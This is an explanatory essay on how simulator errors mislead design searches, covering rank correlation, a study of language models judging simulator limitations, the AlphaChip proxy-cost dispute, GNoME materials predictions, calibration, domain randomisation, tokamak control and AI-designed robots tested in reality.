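Suppose a simulator predicts that design A answers a request in 100 milliseconds and design B in 110, but leaves out the time data takes to cross the network. If the network adds 20 milliseconds to both, the true times are 120 and 130, so A is still the right choice even though both predictions were wrong. If the network adds 20 milliseconds to A and only 5 to B, the true times are 120 and 115, and the search has picked the slower design.

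In general, suppose the simulator puts A ahead by g and omits e_A from A's time and e_B from B's. The order reverses when

e_A − e_B > g,

and choosing A then costs e_A − e_B − g, which is 5 milliseconds here. Only the difference between the errors matters. A simulator that underestimates every time by 30% ranks all designs correctly, while one with an average error of 2% can pick the wrong winner when two designs differ by 1%.

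Two versions of one design usually share most of their simulation errors, so even a crude simulator may be good enough for tuning. A structural search compares designs that work in different ways, and their errors are less likely to cancel. The simulator often ranks designs with almost equal scores in the wrong order, but choosing the wrong one usually loses little performance. Larger losses happen when the simulator omits something that affects one kind of design much more than another.

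### Rank correlation among the best candidates

Developers often summarise how well a simulator orders candidates with a rank correlation. Kendall's version, τ, compares the simulated and real order of every pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A single value of Kendall's τ for all candidates can be misleading. Suppose a simulator ranks ten candidates correctly except that it reverses the best three. Of the 45 pairs, 42 are in the right order and 3 are not, so τ is 0.87. Among the best three, τ is −1, and the search returns the candidate that is actually third-best.

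This example is extreme, but correlation nearly always falls among the best candidates because they differ less from each other. In the earlier example of random error, the standard deviation was 1 for quality and 0.5 for the evaluator's error. The ordinary correlation between score and quality is 0.89 over all candidates, 0.64 among the top 10% by score, 0.53 among the top 1% and 0.46 among the top 0.1%. The simulator's errors are no larger among the top candidates, but the differences in quality are smaller. Rank correlation falls for the same reason. A developer who wants to know whether a simulator can identify the best candidate should therefore measure some of its top candidates in reality and calculate the correlation among those.

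### SIRIS: can language models tell which errors matter?

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho et al., 2026) tested whether language models can judge when a simulator's error changes the best choice. Some program searches already rely on this judgment because they use a language model to read the simulation results and decide which designs to pursue.

The problems concern systems that run a language model for many users. Each problem describes a workload and four candidate designs, and the task is to pick the design with the shortest delay. Delay here means the time within which 95% of requests finish or, in some problems, produce their first output. The designs differ in which server takes each request, where the work continues once a server has read the prompt, or how servers divide long prompts into pieces.

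The researchers used an existing simulator, LLMServingSim, as the reference and made altered copies of it, each with one of seven limitations. Two understate how much earlier work a server can reuse. One gives every pair of GPUs its own network link, although the real GPUs share theirs. The other four miscalculate how long a processing step takes.

For each limitation, the researchers built pairs of workloads. The altered simulator ranks the same design best for both workloads in a pair, while the reference simulator ranks that design best for only one of them. Always trusting the altered simulator therefore solves exactly one problem in each pair, and always rejecting it solves at most one. There were 29 pairs, or 58 problems.

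Many prompts begin with the same text, and a server that has already processed that text can reuse the result. The altered simulator rounds the reusable part down to a multiple of 256 tokens, so 928 reusable tokens count as only 768. The table shows why this limitation can be harmless or decisive by comparing a design that sends each request to the least busy server with one that picks the server with the most reusable text.

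| Workload | Design | Altered simulator | Reference simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many requests at once | Least busy server | 1.050 s | 0.703 s | 0.347 s |
| Many requests at once | Most reusable text | 1.597 s | 1.233 s | 0.364 s |
| Longer shared text | Least busy server | 0.326 s | 0.230 s | 0.096 s |
| Longer shared text | Most reusable text | 0.552 s | 0.180 s | 0.372 s |

On the first workload, the errors for the two designs are large but almost equal, so they cancel when the designs are compared. On the second, the error is 0.276 seconds larger for the design that depends on reuse, which is more than the simulated gap of 0.226 seconds, so the order of the designs reverses.

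Thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models attempted every problem three times. They could read the simulator's code, settings, predictions and logs but could not run or change it. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to review its choice and name any important limitations.

Without a simulator, the models chose correctly 20 to 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the reference simulator, they scored 90 to 100%. With the altered simulators, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and GPT-6.1 Sol 86%, while the other eleven scored 49 to 67%. A model that always followed the altered simulator would have scored 50%.

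Across the thirteen models, 1,238 answers correctly identified the limitation, but 319 of those, about a quarter, still chose the wrong design. In 190 cases, the model kept a recommendation that the limitation had made wrong. In 102, it abandoned a recommendation that was still right, and in the other 27, it replaced a wrong design with another wrong one. Abandoning a sound recommendation typically raised the delay by 14% for the eight models where this was measured.

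The correct answers tended to estimate the size of the error. On a problem with the missing shared network link, GPT-6.1 Sol calculated that the recommended design would take about 3.03 seconds instead of 2.83. The reference simulator gives 3.030, and the design was still the fastest. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same limitation on the same problem, but it called the congestion severe without calculating it and switched to a slower design.

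Telling a model to look harder for flaws had mixed results. When Hwang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the system's description, it identified the limitation in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112. Its correct choices rose only from 110 to 119, because it also began to reject more recommendations that were sound. In two smaller tests, instructing models to compare the limitation's effect on each candidate raised the number of pairs solved from 61 to 74 out of 120. The wording of that instruction is close to the condition for a reversal, so people could usefully make the same comparison themselves.

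The study counts a choice as correct if it agrees with the unaltered LLMServingSim, which is also a simulator and has errors. The researchers made one small comparison on real hardware, running four scheduling policies on two GPUs. Both versions of the simulator recommended the policy that produced the first output fastest in reality. For total output per second, the measurements could not separate the leading policies. No model improved a real system by overruling a simulator. Because half the problems were designed to contain a reversal, the study also can't show how often simulator errors change decisions in ordinary work.

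### Proxy cost and finished chips

In chip placement, the search maximises a stand-in for what people want. A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of which are memories, and up to millions of small logic cells. Macro placement decides where the macros go. Engineers want a chip that is fast and small and uses little power, but to measure those qualities they must place all the cells, route the wires and analyse the result, which takes too long to repeat for every candidate.

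In 2021, Google researchers published a reinforcement-learning method, later named AlphaChip, that places macros one at a time. Its reward is minus the proxy cost, a quick estimate of layout quality. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, calculate it as

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Density measures how crowded the cells are, and congestion measures how much of the routing space the wires would fill. The formula has no term for timing, which is whether signals reach their destinations before the clock's next tick.

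The group at the University of California, San Diego, has revised its paper since 2023 to test later Google releases. It ran layouts from several methods through a full commercial design process. The table gives results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometre technology. The last column is what *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) calls total negative slack, the sum of the amounts by which signal paths exceed their time limits. Lower is better in every column.

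| Method | Proxy cost | Wire after routing | Total timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip with Google's pre-training | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Commercial placer (Cadence) | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| AlphaChip trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 1,203 ns |
| Academic placer (RePlAce) | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

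Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones, has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the reverse is true of the human layout. The method with the better proxy cost also has better timing in only two of the 15 pairs of methods in the table.

The annealed and human layouts have the same wirelength cost, 0.054, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from density and congestion. Yet the routing software completed both layouts without breaking any manufacturing rules, so the score penalised the human layout for crowding that did no visible harm. The score also missed a 10% difference in the length of the final wires, so this case involves ordinary prediction error as well as a mismatched goal.

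BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is the clearest example among the nine combinations of chip and technology that the group tested. On a larger design called MemPool, also at 45 nanometres, annealing beat the human experts on both proxy cost and timing.

In a further test, the group took only good layouts, 30 AlphaChip designs for a processor called Ariane with a proxy cost below 1.0, and calculated Kendall's τ between that cost and each final result. It was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.06 for area, 0.05 for the worst timing failure and 0.09 for the total timing shortfall. With 30 layouts, chance alone typically produces values of about 0.13 in either direction, so the last three are indistinguishable from zero. The proxy cost is therefore a poor way to choose among good layouts, though it may still be useful for rejecting bad ones, which this test left out.

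Repeated runs also suggested that proxy cost is a poor guide to timing. Nine AlphaChip runs on Ariane had proxy costs between 0.934 and 0.965, but their timing shortfalls ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Ten annealing runs had an average shortfall of 94 nanoseconds. The run with the lowest proxy cost had a shortfall of 96, while the smallest shortfall was 37. Putting all ten layouts through the full design process and choosing the best would therefore have given much better timing than choosing by proxy cost, with no more search.

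The field has not replaced this kind of score. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes the effect of placement factors on a chip's final power, speed and area as an open problem, and suggests learning a reward from expert layouts instead. The goal of a 2026 placement contest was still the lowest average proxy cost, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. The winning entry averaged 0.9507.

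### The AlphaChip dispute

The 2021 *Nature* paper claimed that AlphaChip could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones on all key measures. A 2022 internal Google study, which the company declined to publish, found that simulated annealing did better. In 2023, the San Diego group reported that it could not reproduce the claimed advantage. *Nature* began an investigation, and Andrew Kahng, one of the group's leaders, retracted a favourable commentary he had written for the journal. *Nature* later ended the investigation and published an addendum to the paper in September 2024. Google says the investigation "found entirely in our favor", according to Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

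AlphaChip's developers answered their critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), objecting that the San Diego group did not pre-train the system on other chips, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested it on outdated designs. They also note that Google has used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of its TPU chips. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that Google has also used them in its Axion processors.

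The San Diego group then repeated its tests to address these objections. It used the pre-trained network Google released in August 2024, added computing power, trained for twice the suggested number of rounds and included 7-nanometre designs. On Google's public test case, it reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than Google's published 0.787. This is good evidence that the group was running the system properly, although training from scratch still failed on two of the larger designs.

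The new results were also unfavourable to AlphaChip. Annealing had a lower proxy cost on six of the nine combinations, and the commercial placer had the shortest wires on eight. AlphaChip had a smaller total timing shortfall than annealing on five of the nine, though, according to the paper's table (six according to its text). On BlackParrot, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial placer.

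Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* combines the earlier evaluations and also concludes that AlphaChip falls short of existing methods. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The AlphaChip developers say he did not disclose his part in writing one of the papers he reviewed, and the journal has since added a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures. His conclusion adds little independent evidence in any case, because it relies on other people's experiments.

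The San Diego results are strong evidence that the published method does not beat older ones on public designs, but weaker evidence about Google's own chips. Google pre-trained the released network on 20 TPU blocks that outsiders don't have, and the San Diego group deliberately left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with a conventional placement program. Google's use of the layouts in real TPUs shows that its engineers find them acceptable, but not how another method would have done on the same blocks. Google could provide that comparison. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher and critic of the work, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip works, "Google could run the benchmarks themselves".

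### Stable crystals and useful materials

In materials research, stability is often the easiest property to compute. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that a search using neural networks called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 381,000 of them stable. The search generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals and by trying random arrangements of atoms. It used the networks to predict which candidates were likely to be stable, then calculated the energies of those candidates with density functional theory.

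A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. For example, a compound with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom is stable by 0.03 if the best competing mixture has −0.97. Chemists also need a way to make the compound and a use for it. A stable compound may never form if its ingredients react to make something else first. Some useful materials aren't stable by this test, including diamond, which has a higher energy than graphite.

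The calculation also assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, while chemists often make such compounds in a furnace. If equal numbers of two metals can share the same positions in a crystal at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by

kT ln 2

for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C, this is about 0.076 electronvolts. An ordered arrangement that beats the random one by 0.03 in the calculation would therefore lose in the furnace. The atoms might still settle into order as the material cools, but the calculation can't show whether they will.

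This problem was central to the criticism of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023, its team reported that the robots had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days, all of which computers had predicted to be stable. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had made no new materials. They judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

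They also found that the laboratory's automated X-ray analysis was unreliable. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so software that looks for a match with the prediction can report success when the laboratory has made the wrong version. A real experiment is therefore a reliable test of a simulator only if its results are analyzed reliably.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the data better than the software had, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did choose recipes and produce samples without help, but it doesn't justify the count of new materials, the number most people repeated.

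In 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked through GNoME's list of predicted materials and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many resembled known compounds with one element swapped for another, and some contained scarce radioactive elements that would make them impractical. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (736, according to the paper).

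Those 736 compounds support the stability predictions. But the laboratories made them without GNoME's help, so the search didn't lead anyone to them, and they don't show that the remaining predictions are useful. GNoME's developers also picked out 528 possible lithium conductors, which might be useful in batteries. Lithium conduction is closer than stability to what people want from a material, although these are predictions too. A list of stable compounds is a reasonable place to start looking for a useful one, and most of the criticism concerns the claim that the listed compounds were already discoveries.

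### AlphaEvolve's scheduler in simulation and in use

In Google's data centres, the simulated objective was much closer to the real one. Google's scheduler assigns each computing job to a machine. When a machine runs out of memory but still has spare processor capacity, or the reverse, the spare capacity is stranded because no new job can use it. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, the program search described earlier, to find a better rule for choosing machines.

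The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past records of jobs and machines across Google's data centres. The rule it selected is short. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and the scheduler prefers the highest. The last two terms add up to at least 2 and reach that minimum when c and m are equal. A machine on which the job would take 20% of both resources scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. The rule therefore favours machines that the job would leave with a balanced mix of free resources.

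In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the deployed rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. The report gives no separate figure for the simulated gain, so outsiders can't calculate how much it differed from the real one. The claim also comes from the developers. Even so, it is better evidence than most program searches provide. The Berkeley case studies, for example, mainly reported scores from simulators and other offline tests.

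The gain is likely to carry over, because the simulator used records of real jobs and didn't need to model unfamiliar physics, and Google can count stranded capacity directly in its own machines. The developers also tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. But the 0.7% measures recovered capacity, so it doesn't establish how much extra work Google gets done. Jobs that share a machine can slow each other down, for instance by competing for access to memory, and a rule that considers only requested capacity doesn't account for this.

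Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, which advises AlphaEvolve users, recommends measuring an objective directly where the instruments exist, and lists simulation among the alternatives. It suggests a score of −10,000 or lower for programs that fail basic checks. For correctness tests, it recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four out of five tests scores 0.8 and the search can improve on it. But partial credit can also let an incorrect program rank near the top, so users still need a strict pass-or-fail check before they deploy the winner.

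### Correcting chip simulators with data from deployed chips

Google could compare its simulator with machines that were already running. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, a researcher at NVIDIA, proposes making such comparisons a routine part of designing new processors. He argues that a company seriously considers only 50 to 100 structurally different designs for each generation of chips, and he wants language models to propose about 10,000 a week.

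Language models would reject proposed designs with basic flaws, leaving 2,000, and then debate those until 500 remained. Formulas would estimate the performance of the best 100. Custom simulators would test 20 of those, and full simulators would test five. One or two designs a week would go forward.

Sankaralingam accepts that a search this large will favour designs that look better in simulation than they are. His main remedy is data from chips in use, which already record how often they find data in fast memory, how long they wait for it and how much power they consume. Engineers would compare these records with the simulator's predictions and correct the errors that recur. They could start with existing chips, without waiting for the first new design.

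The same records could help correct a wrong objective. Companies often judge a chip by standard test programs, which may differ from what customers run. In one of Sankaralingam's examples, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, grow from 20% to 45% of the work on deployed chips, so the search could give them more weight. But customers may avoid jobs that current chips do badly, so the records can understate the value of a chip that does those jobs well.

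The method is weakest for the first chip of a new kind, since nobody has measurements from it. Sankaralingam acknowledges that predictions for such a chip will be less accurate. He suggests aiming for twice the current performance, so that reaching 1.5 times would still be a success, and testing prototypes on field-programmable gate arrays before manufacture.

Partial calibration could make the comparison worse. Suppose an existing chip takes 120 milliseconds for a task and a new design would take 130. If a simulator omits 20 milliseconds from each, it predicts 100 and 110 and ranks them correctly. If engineers then use data from the existing chip to correct only that chip's prediction, the predictions become 120 and 110, and the new design wrongly appears faster. The correction is safe only if it applies to parts that both designs share, such as memory. Data from old chips can't correct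 errors in how the simulator models a mechanism that none of them contain, and that mechanism is usually the reason for considering the new design.

Average accuracy doesn't remove this risk. LIMINAL, one of the models Sankaralingam would use in the funnel, has an average error of 14.3% after its developers add delays seen in real systems. It could still correctly rank two designs that differ by 5% if they share most of that error, but they are less likely to share it if one uses a new mechanism.

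Sankaralingam's experiments also don't test the proposal's central step by using data from deployed chips to correct a simulator and then checking whether its next choice improves. In the experiments, language models summarised papers, proposed mechanisms and wrote simulators, sometimes in minutes. He reports that 95% of the proposed mechanisms were viable, but another language model made that assessment. A prototype on a gate array would provide some evidence for a first design, because it runs the new logic on real workloads. But its speed and power use differ from those of a manufactured chip, so engineers would still have to predict the chip's.

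## From simulated success to a working machine

A chip company can compare its simulator with years of records from chips in use. Most people who search for designs have no such records and must make their own measurements, which uses up some of the time that simulation saved. They can use the measurements to correct the simulator, to find designs that tolerate its remaining errors, or to avoid designs that it predicts badly.

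### Calibrating the simulator

Engineers can measure some of a simulator's parameters directly. To find the friction between a plastic brick and a board, they can tilt the board until the brick slides. The friction coefficient is the tangent of the board's angle when the brick starts to slide, so an angle of 23° gives a coefficient of 0.42. A motor inside a moving leg is harder to isolate. Engineers can put it on a test stand with a torque sensor, or they can record the whole robot in motion and adjust the simulated motor until the simulated robot moves the same way. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) explains the second method.

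In *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020) measured how much fitting a simulator to real recordings reduces its error. They had motion-capture recordings of a robot arm doing ten simple tasks, such as pushing a block or rolling a cylinder. An evolutionary search adjusted 31 parameters, including masses, friction and the top speed of each joint, in each of five physics engines. The error was the average distance between the real and simulated wrist, plus the distance between the object's real and simulated final positions. Tuning cut this error by 14 to 91%, depending on the task, compared with the best engine on its default settings.

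These errors are on the same recordings the search fitted, so the gain on new movements could be smaller. The results also suggest that the fitted values weren't the arm's true properties. The lowest errors on the ten tasks added up to 0.62 when the search could choose separate settings for each task, and 1.74 when one setting had to fit all ten, compared with 2.30 for the best default. Part of the gap between the first two totals arises because the separate fits could also use a different engine for each task, and because fitting all ten together is a harder search. But a parameter can also compensate for an error it didn't cause. If a simulator ignores the slack in a gearbox, the wrong friction value may reproduce one recording quite well and make the next one worse.

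Adding parameters didn't solve this. With 57 parameters instead of 31, the best result was worse on five of 11 tests, and many searches ran out of time. Collins and colleagues recommend keeping the simulator's default time step and getting accurate values for the objects' friction and each joint's maximum speed. That advice is useful for anyone who can make only a few measurements.

### Domain randomisation

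Calibration always leaves some uncertainty. Domain randomisation deals with it by training a policy on many versions of the simulator, each with different parameters. The search then looks for the policy π that maximises the average score over all of them:

J(π) = E_ξ∼p [ E_τ [ Σ γ^(t−1) r(s_t, a_t) ] ].

Here ξ is a set of simulator parameters, such as the robot's mass and the floor's friction, and p is the distribution engineers draw it from. The inner expectation is the usual reinforcement-learning score in one version of the simulator. It is the average total reward r over a run τ, with later rewards discounted by γ.

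Suppose a robot's fast gait scores 10 on floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.6, but falls and scores 0 on floors with a lower one. A cautious gait scores 7 on any floor. The engineers think the real floor's coefficient is about 0.65. If they vary it evenly between 0.55 and 0.75 in the simulator, the fast gait works on three-quarters of the floors and averages 7.5, so training selects it. If they widen the range to between 0.5 and 0.8, the fast gait averages 6.7, so training selects the cautious gait instead. The robot trained on the wider range then scores 3 points lower than the other if the real coefficient is 0.65, but 7 points higher if it is 0.55.

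A good average isn't a guarantee, though. With the narrower range, training picks a gait that falls on a quarter of its practice floors.

The same trade-off appears in practice. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger errors but makes the learning problem harder and can produce a more conservative policy. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* says that heavy randomisation can do worse than mild randomisation, and that engineers usually have to tune the ranges by hand for each problem. Even a range that includes the true value may not help if the distribution puts almost no probability near it, because the policy then gets little practice there, as *Physical AI* points out.

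The most sensible order of work, given in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), is to calibrate the important parameters first and then randomise only what remains uncertain. Automatic domain randomisation handles part of the second step by starting with a narrow range of parameter values and widening it whenever the policy does well enough. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

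Many published tests of randomisation take place only in simulation. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor, one with fixed dynamics and the other with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10%. The randomised policy scored lower during training, with 398 points compared with 428. Over 1,000 test runs with varied dynamics, it scored 643 and the fixed policy 440. This shows that training with variation helps a policy handle variation, though the test favoured the policy that had trained on this kind of variation. It also doesn't establish that the real quadrotor's dynamics fall within the 10% range.

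### Errors that no parameter can produce

Randomisation can prepare a policy only for errors that the simulator's parameters are able to imitate. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, put this in mathematical form. They write the equation of motion for a simulated robot with altered parameters p as

M q̈ + C + G + τ_contact = τ_input + τ_DR(s; p).

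The left side contains the unaltered terms for inertia, motion-dependent forces, gravity and ground contact, and τ_input is the joint torque that the controller commands. The last term, an extra torque that depends on the robot's state s, contains the whole effect of altering the parameters. For instance, a heavier shin has the same effect as a motor that pulls slightly harder against the movement.

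Randomising p can produce only a certain set of extra torques, and the torque that would make the simulated robot behave like the real one may not be among them. A real gearbox may resist more at some angles than at others, and may respond differently when the joint reverses. A simulator that gives each joint a single friction value can't reproduce either effect. Cha and colleagues state that the real discrepancy must lie in this set. That is probably too strict, since a policy that senses its own movements can correct some errors it never encountered in training.

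Cha and colleagues instead generate the extra torque with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They give the network new random weights at the start of every run, so the policy trains against thousands of different discrepancies instead of one fitted guess. They report that this made walking policies more robust than existing methods did, both in simulation and on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid. Someone still has to set the maximum size of the extra torques, which means choosing between robustness and performance.

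### Controlling a fusion plasma

One of the best-known policies to go from a simulator to a real machine controls the plasma in a tokamak. In 2022, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported testing the policy on the centre's tokamak, TCV. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, shape and current. The policy, a single neural network, replaced these controllers and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

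The team combined several of the methods above. The simulator calculated how the plasma's shape and current respond to the coils, but it simplified what happens inside the plasma. The researchers therefore varied quantities such as the plasma's electrical resistance from run to run. They also penalised the policy for entering states the simulator was unlikely to predict well. On the real machine, a conventional controller started the plasma and then handed over to the policy. The policy held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

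Its greatest advantage over a fixed design is feedback. In the simplest kind of controller, which corrects in proportion to the error, a constant disturbance that would shift the plasma by d shifts it by only

d / (1 + K),

where K is the strength of the correction. With K = 9, an error in the simulator that would move the plasma by 10 millimetres moves it by 1. A wing or an antenna can't correct itself in this way. The team was also controlling a machine that physicists had operated and modelled for decades, whereas a structural search proposes machines that nobody has operated.

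In 2023, the same collaboration reported changes that improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated results. In 2024, Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues at Princeton trained a policy for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, using a model fitted to records of earlier plasma discharges instead of a physics simulator. The policy learned to avoid an instability that can end a discharge. Both projects depended on data from the machines they controlled, which the first used to check its simulator and the second used to build its model.

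### Where the flapping-wing simulator failed

When a search changes the machine itself, the simulator's accuracy can vary greatly from one design to the next. In the flapping-wing study described earlier, Rosser and colleagues measured this variation by giving each wing a complexity score of

C = ½ (B/B_max + S/S_max),

where B is the number of blades in the simulated wing and S is the span. They expected the simulator's error to grow steadily with complexity, because each added blade brings an error of its own. The table averages their results for the 13 evolved wings.

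| Complexity | Wings | Average predicted lift | Average measured lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 to 0.50 | 2 | 3.6 g | 6.2 g |
| 0.54 to 0.62 | 5 | 5.5 g | 7.2 g |
| 0.71 to 0.92 | 6 | 11.3 g | 3.1 g |

Predicted lift keeps rising with complexity, but measured lift peaks in the middle of the range and then falls by more than half. A search guided by the simulator would therefore have moved towards the worst wings. The best real wing has a complexity of 0.54. Rosser and colleagues put the turning point at about 0.6 and suggest that small errors in separate blades start to compound above it.

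The span may matter more than the number of blades. Two of the evolved wings have three blades each, but one is 393 millimetres long and the other 479. The simulator predicted 12.3 grams of lift for the longer wing and 8.0 for the shorter one. In reality, the longer wing produced 2.3 grams and the shorter one 7.2. The two wings also differ in other ways, so this pair can't show that span was the cause. A designer could test the idea cheaply, since each wing cost about a dollar in materials and took two hours to assemble.

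### Avoiding designs that the simulator predicts badly

Lowering the scores of designs that the simulator predicts badly works only if engineers know which designs those are. They can estimate this once they have built a few. In the simplest version, the search maximises

J_sim(x) − λ d(x),

where d(x) is the expected difference between simulation and reality for design x, estimated from similar designs that people have built, and λ sets how much that difference matters. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed a method of this kind for robot controllers, called the transferability approach. As Rosser and colleagues describe it, the method tries selected controllers on the real robot, measures how far each result differs from the simulation, and makes the search less likely to return to regions where the difference was large.

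The wing data show what such a rule can gain and lose. Predicted and measured lift differ by less than 2 grams for five of the 13 evolved wings and by at least 3 grams for the other eight. Without a penalty, an engineer would choose the wing with the highest predicted lift, which produced 4.4 grams. Among the five wings that the simulator predicted well, the one with the highest prediction produced 7.2 grams.

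But the rule also excludes the best wing, because the simulator had greatly underestimated its lift. A penalty on every large difference between simulation and reality treats designs that do better than simulated the same as designs that do worse. Rosser and colleagues therefore gave their measure of the gap a sign to separate the two cases. Engineers could use the sign to avoid only the regions where designs do worse in reality than in simulation, and to run more physical tests in regions where they do better.

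### RoboBuilder's task

Engineers can also alternate between simulation and physical tests, using each failure to improve the next round. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested this process on machines that AI agents designed from scratch. The MIT group gave coding agents about 3,000 parts of 132 types, including bricks, beams, gears, wheels and motors. The agents had to design robots to cross ten obstacles, each with three levels of difficulty: a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate.

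A candidate is a list of parts and connections, plus a timed program for the motors. The robots have no sensors, so they can't correct errors as they move. To pass in simulation, a robot must reach the goal within a time limit and stay upright there for five seconds. It must do this from the normal start, from a start shifted by 1 millimetre, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds. An agent had 30 simulations to find a design that passed. If it failed, it got 30 more and could design one 3D-printed part and use up to four copies of it.

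People then built every design that passed and ran it on a real course. The group defines the sim-to-real gap as

Δ = Pr(real failure | simulated pass).

This gap is a failure rate over many designs, whereas |J_sim − J_real| describes a single design. The failure rate is easy to measure and is what a builder wants to know, but it leaves out designs that fail in the simulator and would have worked if built.

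### From none of 15 to two in three

The group's first simulator used published data for the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. If the true success rate for such designs had been 18% or more, the chance of all 15 failing would have been at most 5%.

Before the main test, the researchers let one of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correct the simulator. It asked for bench measurements, which people carried out, such as hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way and tilting the course boards until a brick slid. One type of pin, used in the simulator to hold a joint still, turned out to resist a torque of only 4.5 newton-millimetres instead of the assumed 24.5.

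The agent then compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same robots, moment by moment. It adjusted parameters and added effects that the simulator lacked, including joints that come apart under load, gears that slip, chains that skip and a battery whose voltage drops when the motors work hard. It kept a change only if the simulator then reproduced the training videos and the change held for a separate set of validation runs. The corrected simulator predicted the outcome of 35 of 38 filmed runs, including nine of the ten validation runs. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent had used the validation runs to help decide which changes to keep.

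The 86 designs that later passed in the corrected simulator provided a better test, since none of them had been used in the calibration. They were produced by four agents, Opus 5.5, the smaller related model Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent attempted all 30 tasks, for a total of 40 attempts at each level.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share of simulated passes | Share of all attempts |
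|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 40 | 30 | 77% | 75% |
| 2 | 28 of 40 | 19 | 68% | 48% |
| 3 | 19 of 40 | 8 | 42% | 20% |
| All | 86 of 120 | 57 | 66% | 48% |

The gap Δ is therefore 34% overall and 58% at the hardest level. With only 19 robots at that level, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 64%. The designs differed before and after calibration, so the change from 0 to 66% doesn't isolate calibration's effect. But luck is unlikely to explain such a large change, and the bench tests had found specific errors that would have broken the first robots.

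### Redesign after a real failure

At the two easier levels, 49 of the 67 robots that passed in simulation (73%) also crossed the real course. The group sent each of the 18 failures back to the agent that had designed it. The agent compared videos of the real attempt with the simulation and wrote down where they differed. It could then change its copy of the simulator within tight limits, as long as the original robot then failed in simulation too. Finally, it proposed a new robot, which had to pass the normal test and at least three of five simulations with varied motor strength, timing and uncertain parameters. This is a small-scale use of domain randomisation.

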